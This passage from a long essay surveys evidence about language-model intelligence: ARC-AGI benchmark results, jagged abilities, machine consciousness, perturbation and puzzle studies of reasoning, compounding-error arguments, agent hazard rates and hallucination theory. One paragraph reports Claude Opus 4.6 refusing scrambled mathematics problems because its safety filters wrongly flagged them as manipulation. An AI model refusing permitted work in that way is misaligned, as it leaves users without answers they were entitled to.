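In one puzzle from Chollet's paper, the rule is to find the object that appears most often. A solver first has to see the coloured cells as forming separate objects, then work out why the answer contains one object and not another. A single example might also fit other rules, such as choosing the largest object or the one nearest a corner, but further examples eliminate these. The puzzles use no words and require only basic knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea that objects persist. Chollet reported that a typical person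 could solve most of them without practice.

The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes how competitors approached the puzzles. The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the leading method trained a network a little further on each puzzle's examples. Chollet and Mike Knoop, who had co-founded the organisation, released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and a third version a year later.

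ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, has a handful of controls, and must discover the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. The Decoder reported at the launch that people had solved all 135 games and that no leading model scored even 1 percent.

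| Date | Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition winner | about 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Leading competition method | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 24% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Leading commercial models | below 1% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
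| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 | 70.3% or 100%, depending on the harness |

The November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except the 70.3 percent, which comes from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Faisal also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2 percent.

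The high scores on the first two versions are weaker evidence of learning ability than they seem. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful attempts, millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks something like this has happened, perhaps by accident. While solving a puzzle that used only numbers, Google's Gemini 3 referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the colours ARC assigns to the numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. In Chollet's formula, such practice belongs in the denominator. An ARC score is just the percentage of puzzles solved, with no deduction for what the model already knew. A score of 98.5 percent therefore does not measure intelligence as he defined it.

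The first big jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores raised similar doubts. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 was developed after the benchmark's new format became public. Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with familiar mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

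GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to dismiss. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with about 500 members of the public. Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels, and on average about half as many. It kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were and which moves had to come next. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It says people are still more efficient than brute-force methods, but that the leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

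These figures come from the more generous of the two harnesses, which lets the model keep both its notes and its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. The standard harness keeps only the notes. It is better for comparing different companies' models, but the more generous harness seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because a human player also remembers what she was thinking a moment ago.

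In March the Foundation wrote that a system would beat ARC-AGI-3 if it matched human efficiency, on average, in private games it had not seen before. Astra did this within six months. Anyone who had cited ARC as evidence that language models can't adapt to new problems should count the result against that view. The Foundation still declines to call Astra an AGI, saying that the games, unlike the world, are small and predictable and have fixed goals. It said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. According to Faisal, a fourth version, due in early 2027, will test whether systems can come up with genuinely new ideas.

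Some readers will see this as moving the goalposts. The organisation answers that its tests are supposed to measure whatever gap remains, so each has to be replaced once machines pass it. That is a sensible way to design tests, but it means that failing the newest one shows only that somebody has found something a system can't yet do, not that the system lacks intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while Chollet's may be so tight that it measures an aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

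### Jagged intelligence

We can infer a lot about a person's abilities from a few samples of performance. A student who can solve hard calculus problems can almost certainly add fractions. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), Melanie Mitchell argues that this inference fails for language models. Their abilities are "jagged", meaning that a system may be superb at one task and fail at another that looks to us the same or easier. Rewording a problem can cause a failure. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

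Mitchell's complaint about exams resembles Chollet's about chess. A bar exam is a reasonable test of a would-be lawyer because its designers could assume, for instance, that no candidate had memorised a large part of the internet. If that assumption is false, a pass may not predict what it normally predicts. A system can also reach right answers for bad reasons. Mitchell describes a network that identified malignant skin lesions in photographs very accurately. Doctors more often put a ruler beside a lesion when it was malignant, and the network had partly learned to treat rulers as a sign of malignancy.

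The ruler example is a modest, real-world case of Block's point. Two systems can give the same answers on every picture in a test but reach them differently, and the difference appears when someone photographs a harmless mole next to a ruler. So a hospital has a practical reason to care how a system reaches its answers, whatever it thinks "intelligence" means.

Mitchell traces the jaggedness to how the models learn. People are curious, intervene in the world, have bodies and care about what happens to them, while a model in pretraining passively predicts text. She infers that any world models these systems have are "not like ours". The odd pattern of errors supports that inference. It is less clear that bodies and caring make the difference, since GPT-6 Astra has neither and, three months after her essay appeared, was learning unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need.

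Chen and colleagues could accept nearly all of this. They call the new intelligence "alien", and a system with a jagged profile can still have great breadth and depth. But jaggedness weakens their comparison with how we judge other people. We can infer a person's general ability from a conversation and a few solved problems because human abilities tend to be correlated. If a system's abilities are not, its good performance on a thousand tasks is somewhat weaker evidence about the next task than about those it has already done.

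### Consciousness as a separate claim

All of these arguments concern what a system can do or how it does it. A conscious being also has experiences, such as the taste of coffee or the feeling of pain. A system might conceivably pass every test described above without experiencing anything. A newborn baby would fail all of them but is presumably conscious.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, doubts that consciousness will come with intelligence. He thinks people expect it to mainly because the two occur together in humans. The same program can run on different computers, so we can separate what it does from the machine it runs on. Seth argues that brains can't be divided this way, because what a neuron does can't be separated from its chemistry and the work of staying alive. In his view, the most basic feelings come from the predictions the brain constantly makes about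 the state of the body, such as its heartbeat and temperature, to help keep it alive. A language model has no body to regulate. Seth points out that simulating a storm on a computer doesn't make anything wet. Simulating a brain would produce experience only if experience is a kind of computation, and he thinks people assume this much too easily.

David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, has long defended the opposite view with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to their neighbours exactly as the neurons did, so your behaviour stays the same. If consciousness needs living cells, yours must fade or vanish at some point while you sincerely insist that nothing has changed. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. Seth replies that no chip could duplicate everything a living neuron does. That may be true, but the thought experiment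 is only about what would follow if one could. It also offers little support for the view that ChatGPT is conscious, because it concerns a machine that copies the organisation of a human brain, which a language model doesn't do.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agrees with Seth that present systems are not conscious, and has said that only biological beings can be. In an August 2025 essay, he predicted that within two or three years companies would be able to build "seemingly conscious AI", with a memory, a personality and convincing talk of its own feelings. His main worry is that many users would believe it was conscious and campaign for its rights, at the expense of humans and animals who really can suffer. He wants companies to design models that don't seem conscious. The danger he describes is real whether or not any machine is conscious, as the case of Blake Lemoine and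 LaMDA suggests, so it isn't evidence for or against machine consciousness.

Other researchers think confidence in either direction is premature. In 2023 a group led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long listed 14 features that the leading scientific theories of consciousness treat as important. One is a "global workspace", a limited channel that makes selected information available to the whole system. They judged that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with many of the features. They assumed for the sake of argument that the right computations would be enough for consciousness, which Seth disputes.

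Chalmers gave rough numbers the same year, putting the chance that the language models of the day were conscious below 10 percent. He thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that within a decade there would be successors with senses, memory, unified goals and other features those models lacked, and at least a 50 percent chance that such systems would be conscious. Multiplying the two gives at least 25 percent. These figures only state an opinion precisely, but they show that someone can doubt that current models are conscious and still take seriously the possibility that later ones will be.

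Salvaggio's objection is strongest against asking models whether they have experiences. A model trained on human writing about feelings would probably describe an inner life fluently, as LaMDA did, whether or not it had one. We can check intelligence in other ways, such as by running the code a model writes, but there is no agreed check for experience. The philosopher Tom McClelland argues that we should remain agnostic about machine consciousness, perhaps permanently, because all our evidence about what produces consciousness comes from creatures with brains.

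Anthropic has responded to this uncertainty with precautions that are easy to take. In April 2025 it announced a research programme on the possible welfare of its models, and that August it gave two of them the ability to end a conversation with a persistently abusive user. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 describes the model's moral status as deeply uncertain. A company could follow both this example and most of Suleyman's advice by studying whether its models have experiences while taking care not to train them to claim any. But training them to *deny* having experiences would make their reports even less useful to the people studying them.

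## What failures on puzzles and reworded problems show

Melanie Mitchell's observation that rewording a problem can make a model fail is the basis of a popular argument against machine reasoning. It goes roughly like this:

1. If a system reasons its way to an answer, changing a detail that doesn't affect the answer won't make it fail.
2. Language models do fail when such details change.
3. So they weren't reasoning. They were matching the problem to similar ones in their training data.

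The argument is about how models reach their answers, so a high score on the original problems does not address it. Its first premise is true of an ideal reasoner, but irrelevant details also mislead people. The sceptic must therefore show that models' failures differ from people's in kind or size.

### Altered school problems

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple tested this in *GSM-Symbolic*, using GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, filled in each template 50 times, and gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 25 models. They also wrote versions with extra conditions, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but isn't.

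In one problem of the last type, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

The table gives the percentage of problems that some of the models solved:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
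|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did, and 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original problems than on a typical altered set. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data, which is called test contamination. But most of these drops are small. On 100 questions, a model that can solve 85 percent of such problems will quite often score 81 or 89 by chance. Desi Ivanova and two co-authors argued that the drops are not statistically significant under a more suitable test. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that this follows from Ivanova's assumptions, though they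 don't adopt them.

Adding conditions to a problem makes it harder for anyone, so lower scores on such problems are weak evidence of pattern matching. The best model, o1-preview, scored almost as well with the added conditions.

The irrelevant clauses are much better evidence, because even o1-preview lost about 15 points. One could excuse some of the errors, since school problems seldom contain irrelevant information and a sensible reader assumes every clause matters. For example, one question asked how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, and a person might well think the asker wanted the donated items left out. But this doesn't excuse the errors on the kiwi problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed two small models eight solved problems in which the right solution ignored such a clause, and neither model improved. They didn't give the problems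 to schoolchildren, so their remark that a pupil with real understanding wouldn't vary so much is a guess.

### The Illusion of Thinking

By June 2025 companies were selling "reasoning models", which write out a long train of thought before they answer. That month several of the same researchers tested these models in a more famous paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They used puzzles instead of mathematics problems, partly to avoid contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training data. People had done better on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition than on the 2024 one, but models did worse, perhaps because they had seen the older questions in training. Puzzles also let the researchers raise the difficulty one step at a time and check every move with a program.

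The study used four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps the positions of red and blue checkers along a line. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

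Each model made 25 attempts at each level of difficulty, and could write up to 64,000 tokens. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning versions or better. On moderately hard ones, the reasoning versions did better. Beyond some level of difficulty, the accuracy of both fell to about zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks. As puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models started to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method didn't help, which Shojaee and colleagues found especially surprising, since following a method should be easier than discovering one.

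Gary Marcus wrote in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the results further supported his view that these models can't reason reliably about problems unlike their training data. The programmer Simon Willison saw the paper as a more thorough version of the usual trick questions, and thought its title had drawn more attention than the paper deserved.

### Which objections survived

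The best-known reply is Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its first objection is that the models ran out of room. To move n disks, you have to move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the other n − 1 back on top of it. So each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, and the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Lawsen estimated that a model needs about ten tokens to write down a move:

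| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Fits in 64,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | about 2,600 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,200 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 | Yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 82,000 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 328,000 | No |

No model could have written out the answer for 15 disks, so it was a mistake to count this as a failure of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the cases above 12 disks. But the output limit can't explain why accuracy collapsed at eight. Lawsen acknowledges this in his revised text and suggests instead that the models chose to stop early, since one had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models went wrong long before they stopped. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255.

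*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the length objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time continuing from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more disks, so the length of the answers was not the whole problem.

Lawsen's objection about River Crossing was correct. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, and Apple's team had marked models wrong for not solving it. They now report only the cases with fewer than six pairs, though they describe the larger ones as "less suitable" rather than impossible. They add that the models they tested mostly failed from three pairs onwards, where the solution takes just 11 moves. This is a good answer for those models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with puzzles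 that used a two-person boat, as the three-pair puzzle does. It struggled mainly with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

It also solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that holds four people. This is easier than it sounds, because the nearly 200 crossings repeat one pattern. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, until everyone is over.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. He concluded that they understood the method and had failed only to type out the moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and compare the models to a student who wants to use software in a calculus exam. They are right that a Tower of Hanoi program is weak evidence of understanding, because writing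 one is a standard exercise for beginners. A better test would use a problem whose solution nobody has published.

### How the models of 2026 do

Irrelevant information in a problem misleads recent models much less than it did older ones. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made 4,473 variants of 100 school problems. On a scale where 1 is perfect and heavily altered problems count for more, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.98 on unaltered problems and 0.97 on problems with irrelevant sentences. Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well on both. The older GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.89 to 0.68. The weakness had not disappeared completely, however. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) includes a conversation in which OpenAI's o3 tried to use irrelevant numbers.

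Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, scrambled AIME problems in 13 ways, such as reversing every word or writing the text up and down the columns of a grid. They told the models how to decode the problems. GPT-5.4 lost 3 percent of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 percent, while models that anyone can download lost up to 54 percent.

Neither result rules out memorisation, because the rewording left the answers unchanged. A model that recognised the original problem could recall its answer. *GSM-Symbolic* was a better test for memorisation because it changed the numbers, and therefore the answers.

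Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, avoided the difficulty by generating their problems at random. ("OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) In each problem, a hidden rule turns a row of zeros and ones into a single 0 or 1. The rule consists of many terms, each of which is true if its own switch and three particular digits are all 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of terms are true. The model gets the terms discovered so far and 32 rows with their outputs, and has to find the next term from 220 possibilities. It must first work out what the known terms contribute to every row.

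| Terms already known | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

The collapse Apple reported therefore still happens in much stronger models, though these two are no longer their companies' best. But it almost entirely disappears when the models can write and run a program, and this time they can't have copied the solution from a textbook.

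The two sides will read this table differently. With 127 known terms, about half of them switched on in a typical row, the model must make some 2,000 small checks before it can look for the answer. Few people would try that in their heads, and nobody would conclude from their refusal that they couldn't reason. But Shojaee and colleagues define what they are testing partly as the ability to carry out logical steps reliably, and the models without tools lack that ability.

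Running code doesn't prevent every kind of error. *Reasoning, Code, or Both* (2026) reports that on the *GSM-Symbolic* problems, having the model write a program to solve the problem was the least robust method. If a model misreads the question and writes code based on that misreading, running the code won't correct the mistake.

### Performance and competence

Linguists distinguish competence, what somebody knows how to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who is tired may lose track of a long sentence without having forgotten any grammar. Sceptics infer from a model's bad performance that it lacks competence, but a model can perform badly for reasons unrelated to its ability to reason.

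The clearest example is Claude Opus 4.6, whose accuracy on Golikov's scrambled problems fell by 52 percent, mostly because it refused to answer rather than because it reasoned badly. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate the model.

People's performance also depends on wording. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule about letters and numbers, and most choose wrongly. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox gave people a version about who is old enough to drink beer. About three-quarters got it right, although the logic was the same. Either most people don't reason, or it is possible to reason and still do much better on familiar problems. If the second is true, premise 1 is too strong.

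But "that was only a performance error" can excuse any failure, so anyone who says it should be able to name the obstacle and show that removing it helps. Koplow and colleagues did this. They let two smaller models solve one step by running code, then left the working program in view but turned off the ability to run it. On the next step the models did no better than guessing, so they could write down a correct method but couldn't carry it out unaided. By contrast, when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the supposed obstacle of long answers, the Tower of Hanoi failures remained, so the length of the answers was a bad excuse for them.

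Researchers can also look for the step at which a model goes wrong. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and has them report the new position after every move, so that a bad choice of move can be distinguished from a mistake about where the pieces are. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) examines which parts inside a model are responsible when an irrelevant clause causes an error.

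Success is as hard to interpret as failure because, as with ARC, a good score may come from memory or practice. Training on a well-known trick question can correct a model's answer without fixing what caused the mistake, so passing last year's test is only modest evidence that models now reason better. New problems of the same kind are a fairer test.

Single failures also go out of date quickly. The blogger twilightpatriot, in *Can Machines Think Redux*, had found that every model failed to list the Super Bowls in which the winning score was a prime number, and took this as a sign that they couldn't combine two subjects that rarely occur together in writing. Eleven months later the models mostly passed, by writing code. He has moved on to new tests and doesn't count this result, because a person with the list wouldn't need code. That is true, but he had explained the original failure by saying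 that the models could not "effectively think about" football scores and primes at the same time, and a program that picks out the prime scores has to combine the two.

### What would support the sceptic

To support the sceptic's case, failures should depend on how common the material is in the training data rather than on how hard the problem is. They should appear on fresh problems that attentive people solve, and remain when the model has enough room, clear instructions and the ability to run code. They should also persist in new generations of models, except on examples that critics have published. Golikov's results with downloadable models come fairly close, since the models solved competition mathematics in its usual format but did far worse when the same text ran in an unusual direction. However, splitting words into single letters also disrupts the tokens a model reads, so the difficulty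 is as much with reading as with reasoning. Errors that grow with the amount of bookkeeping and vanish when the model can run a program, as in Koplow's experiment, are evidence against the sceptic's case.

Golsefid found a failure that fits the sceptic's description better. Some of the variants had an impossible premise, so the right response was to object. All four models noticed missing information 92 to 95 percent of the time when a problem needed it. But o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini objected to only 7 or 8 percent of the impossible premises, and otherwise did the arithmetic and gave a number. This looks very much like recognising a type of problem without considering what it describes, and the more capable models were no better at objecting than GPT-4o-mini. The result calls for some caution because the prompt had told the models to return a numerical answer, another language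 model did the grading, and the smallest model tested objected 47 percent of the time, which is hard to explain on any theory. All four models are also well behind the current ones, so the test is worth repeating on those, with a prompt that allows them to say that a question makes no sense.

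## Arguments that word prediction has a built-in ceiling

Some critics argue that certain weaknesses of language models come from the method itself, so no future model of the same kind can overcome them. Language models write one token at a time, learn from a fixed collection of examples, and stop changing when training ends. Several of these critics offer a formula or a proof, and the disputes are mostly about whether the assumptions behind the mathematics describe real systems.

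### Errors that compound

The best-known formula comes from Yann LeCun, who put it on a slide that PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes. ("Auto-regressive" means that the model chooses each token in light of the ones before it.) LeCun assumes that every token has the same probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, that these errors are independent, and that nothing later can undo one. Then

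P(an answer of n tokens is correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37 percent of the time. An answer of 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, is correct about once in 23,000 attempts. Training can make e smaller, but unless e is zero, the probability of a correct answer still approaches zero as answers get longer. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

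Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and questions the assumptions, especially the one that errors are permanent. A model that notices a slip halfway through a calculation and redoes the step has made an error and recovered from it. The table shows how much this matters when e is 0.01:

| What happens after an error | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
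|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing ever repairs it | 37% | 0.004% | effectively 0 |
| The model repairs 99 in 100 errors at once and never repairs the others | 99% | 90% | 0.005% |
| Each later token has a 10% chance of repairing it | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Repairing a fixed share of errors only delays the collapse, but a lasting chance of recovery prevents it. The last row uses the alternative that Miranda proposes to test, in which the model moves between being on track and off track. If r is the chance of recovery at each step, the probability that a long answer is on track when it ends is r/(e + r), which here is 0.1/0.11, or about 91%. This probability matters for the solution to a mathematics problem, but not for a text in which every sentence has to be right as first written.

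The first row doesn't describe current models. Reasoning models can write 10,000 tokens about a competition problem and still solve it. If errors were permanent, a model would need an error rate below about one in 14,000 tokens to do that even half the time. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun has called independence a strong assumption.

It may also be wrong to count every token. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite studies in which only 5 to 10 percent of tokens depended on distant context, while the others became easier to predict as the text went on. If only 50 of 1,000 tokens could go wrong, the formula would give 61 percent instead of 0.004 percent. That alone would not be enough for very long answers, because 5 percent of a million tokens is still 50,000. The number of difficult tokens has to grow more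 slowly than the text, and whether it does depends on the task. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) cites a test in which a system with a search tool answered about 60 percent of questions that depended on a single fact, however long the document was. The paper predicts that failures will rise steeply when the number of facts or linked steps grows with the problem.

Errors can also depend on each other in a way that supports LeCun's argument. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the plan and knowledge needed for a long task, so they only had to carry out the steps. The models were more likely to make mistakes when their context contained their earlier mistakes. Making the models bigger did not reduce this effect, but letting them think before answering did.

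According to a theorem in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), every task has a maximum reliability that no model can exceed, and generating token by token makes reliability worse. This seems to strengthen LeCun's conclusion, but the part about generation measures the output's distance from a reference text in a way that assumes later tokens never undo an earlier error. That assumption is reasonable for copying out a text, but LeCun needed to show that it holds for a chain of reasoning.

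LeCun's preferred alternative is an "energy-based" model, which gives a single score to a whole answer. According to *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026), this avoids committing to one token at a time, but turning the scores into probabilities requires a sum over every possible answer, which is far too large to compute. Language models with an outside checker get part of the same benefit with less computation. For example, a proof-checking program also checks the whole proof once it is written, and the model can try again if the proof fails.

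### How agents fail on long tasks

The philosopher Toby Ord found something like LeCun's formula in data about agents. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had given agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed people on the same tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need. He borrowed the term "hazard rate" for this chance from the study of survival times. If h is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, then

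P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^(t/h)

So h works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50 percent chance of doing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The best model in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a half-life of 59 minutes. The formula predicts that it would succeed 80 percent of the time on 19-minute tasks, while METR's estimate for that success rate was 15 minutes. For 99 percent reliability, the predicted task length is only 51 seconds.

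Ord took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, for which the formula predicts 6 percent success at 12 hours, but their success rate at 12 hours was still above 20 percent.

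In February 2026 Ord changed his mind, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the old formula. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports values of about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. Suppose that h is one hour in each case:

| k | 6-minute task | 1-hour task | 4-hour task |
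|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 50% | 6% |
| 0.6 (agents) | 84% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 50% | 31% |

The new curve predicts higher success rates for agents on long tasks and lower rates on short ones. It also makes high reliability very hard to estimate. Ord notes that METR's own curve fits the data about as well, but gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long.

However, a curve like this can't show whether the hazard falls within a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and agents survive each hour of an easy task with 90 percent probability and each hour of a hard one with 10 percent. They then succeed at 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 41 percent of two-hour tasks. The second figure is well above the 25 percent that the same constant hazard for all tasks would give, although the hazard within each task never changes, because almost all the longer tasks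 that agents complete are easy. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves the general point and suggests getting round it by running the same task twice. In the example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 41 percent of the time, the same rate as one run of a two-hour task. If the hazard fell within tasks, the two-hour run would succeed at least as often as the pair. Using this method on METR's data, Zhao found no model for which the data clearly favoured a falling hazard. For five leading models in METR's first data release, the data favoured a rising hazard, but in a later release the result depended on how human times were measured. Zhao warns that the same pattern could appear because human time is a loose measure of difficulty for a machine. Ord's original suspicion that agents recover badly may therefore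 have been right, but repeated runs of the same task at several lengths would test it much better. Even a constant hazard does not put a ceiling on task length, since a better agent can have a longer half-life.

### Whether false statements are unavoidable

Hallucination may also be a permanent defect. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli (2024) offered a proof that every language model must sometimes give false answers. It uses Georg Cantor's method for showing that no list can contain all the real numbers. They list all language models and all questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 to differ from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 to differ from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about infinitely many questions.

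This proof applies to every computer program, and to people too if a program could reproduce their answers. It shows that no program can be right about everything in every possible world, but it does so by constructing a world where the correct answers are chosen to make the models wrong. It gives no reason to think a model must invent a book or a birthday in the real world. Xu and colleagues formally define a hallucination as any output other than the correct answer, so "I don't know" would count as one.

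Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave a more informative result about models that have only been through pretraining. They connected generating statements with classifying them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true ones drawn from the kind of text the model trained on, and half are plausible falsehoods drawn at random. We can use any language model to take the quiz by marking a statement true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. Each falsehood that gets through is one that the model will sometimes write. This leads to

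rate of false output ≥ 2 × (error rate on the quiz) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of true statements, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of its training text. A birthday question has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny. If δ is also close to zero, a model that gets 10 percent of the quiz wrong will state a wrong birthday at least about 20 percent of the time.

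A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't infer a stranger's birthday from his name. Kalai and colleagues use the number of such facts a model saw exactly once in training to estimate how many it never saw, a method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, then about 20 percent of the birthdays in new questions of the same kind will not have appeared at all, and the model should get at least about that many wrong. These errors are expected on the birthdays it never saw, since it may well have memorised the ones it saw once.

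A model can avoid these errors by abstaining. If it answers "I don't know" to everything, its error rate is zero. The inequality allows this because people don't write that way, so δ is large. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, but later training can raise it again. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that never hallucinates would be easy to build. It could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator, and otherwise say that it doesn't know. The theorem therefore limits how many arbitrary facts a model can know, but the model can still admit ignorance of the rest.

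"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucination partly to tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so that a model scores better on average by guessing. The paper proposes deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is how confident a model should be before it answers. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, and answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 75 percent sure.

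Current language models differ widely in how often they guess, according to tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. A model could score zero by never answering, so a low rate is useful only if the model also gets many questions right. Because all the systems tested are language models, the wide spread suggests that much of the guessing depends on how developers train them.

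### A proof that human behaviour is too hard to learn

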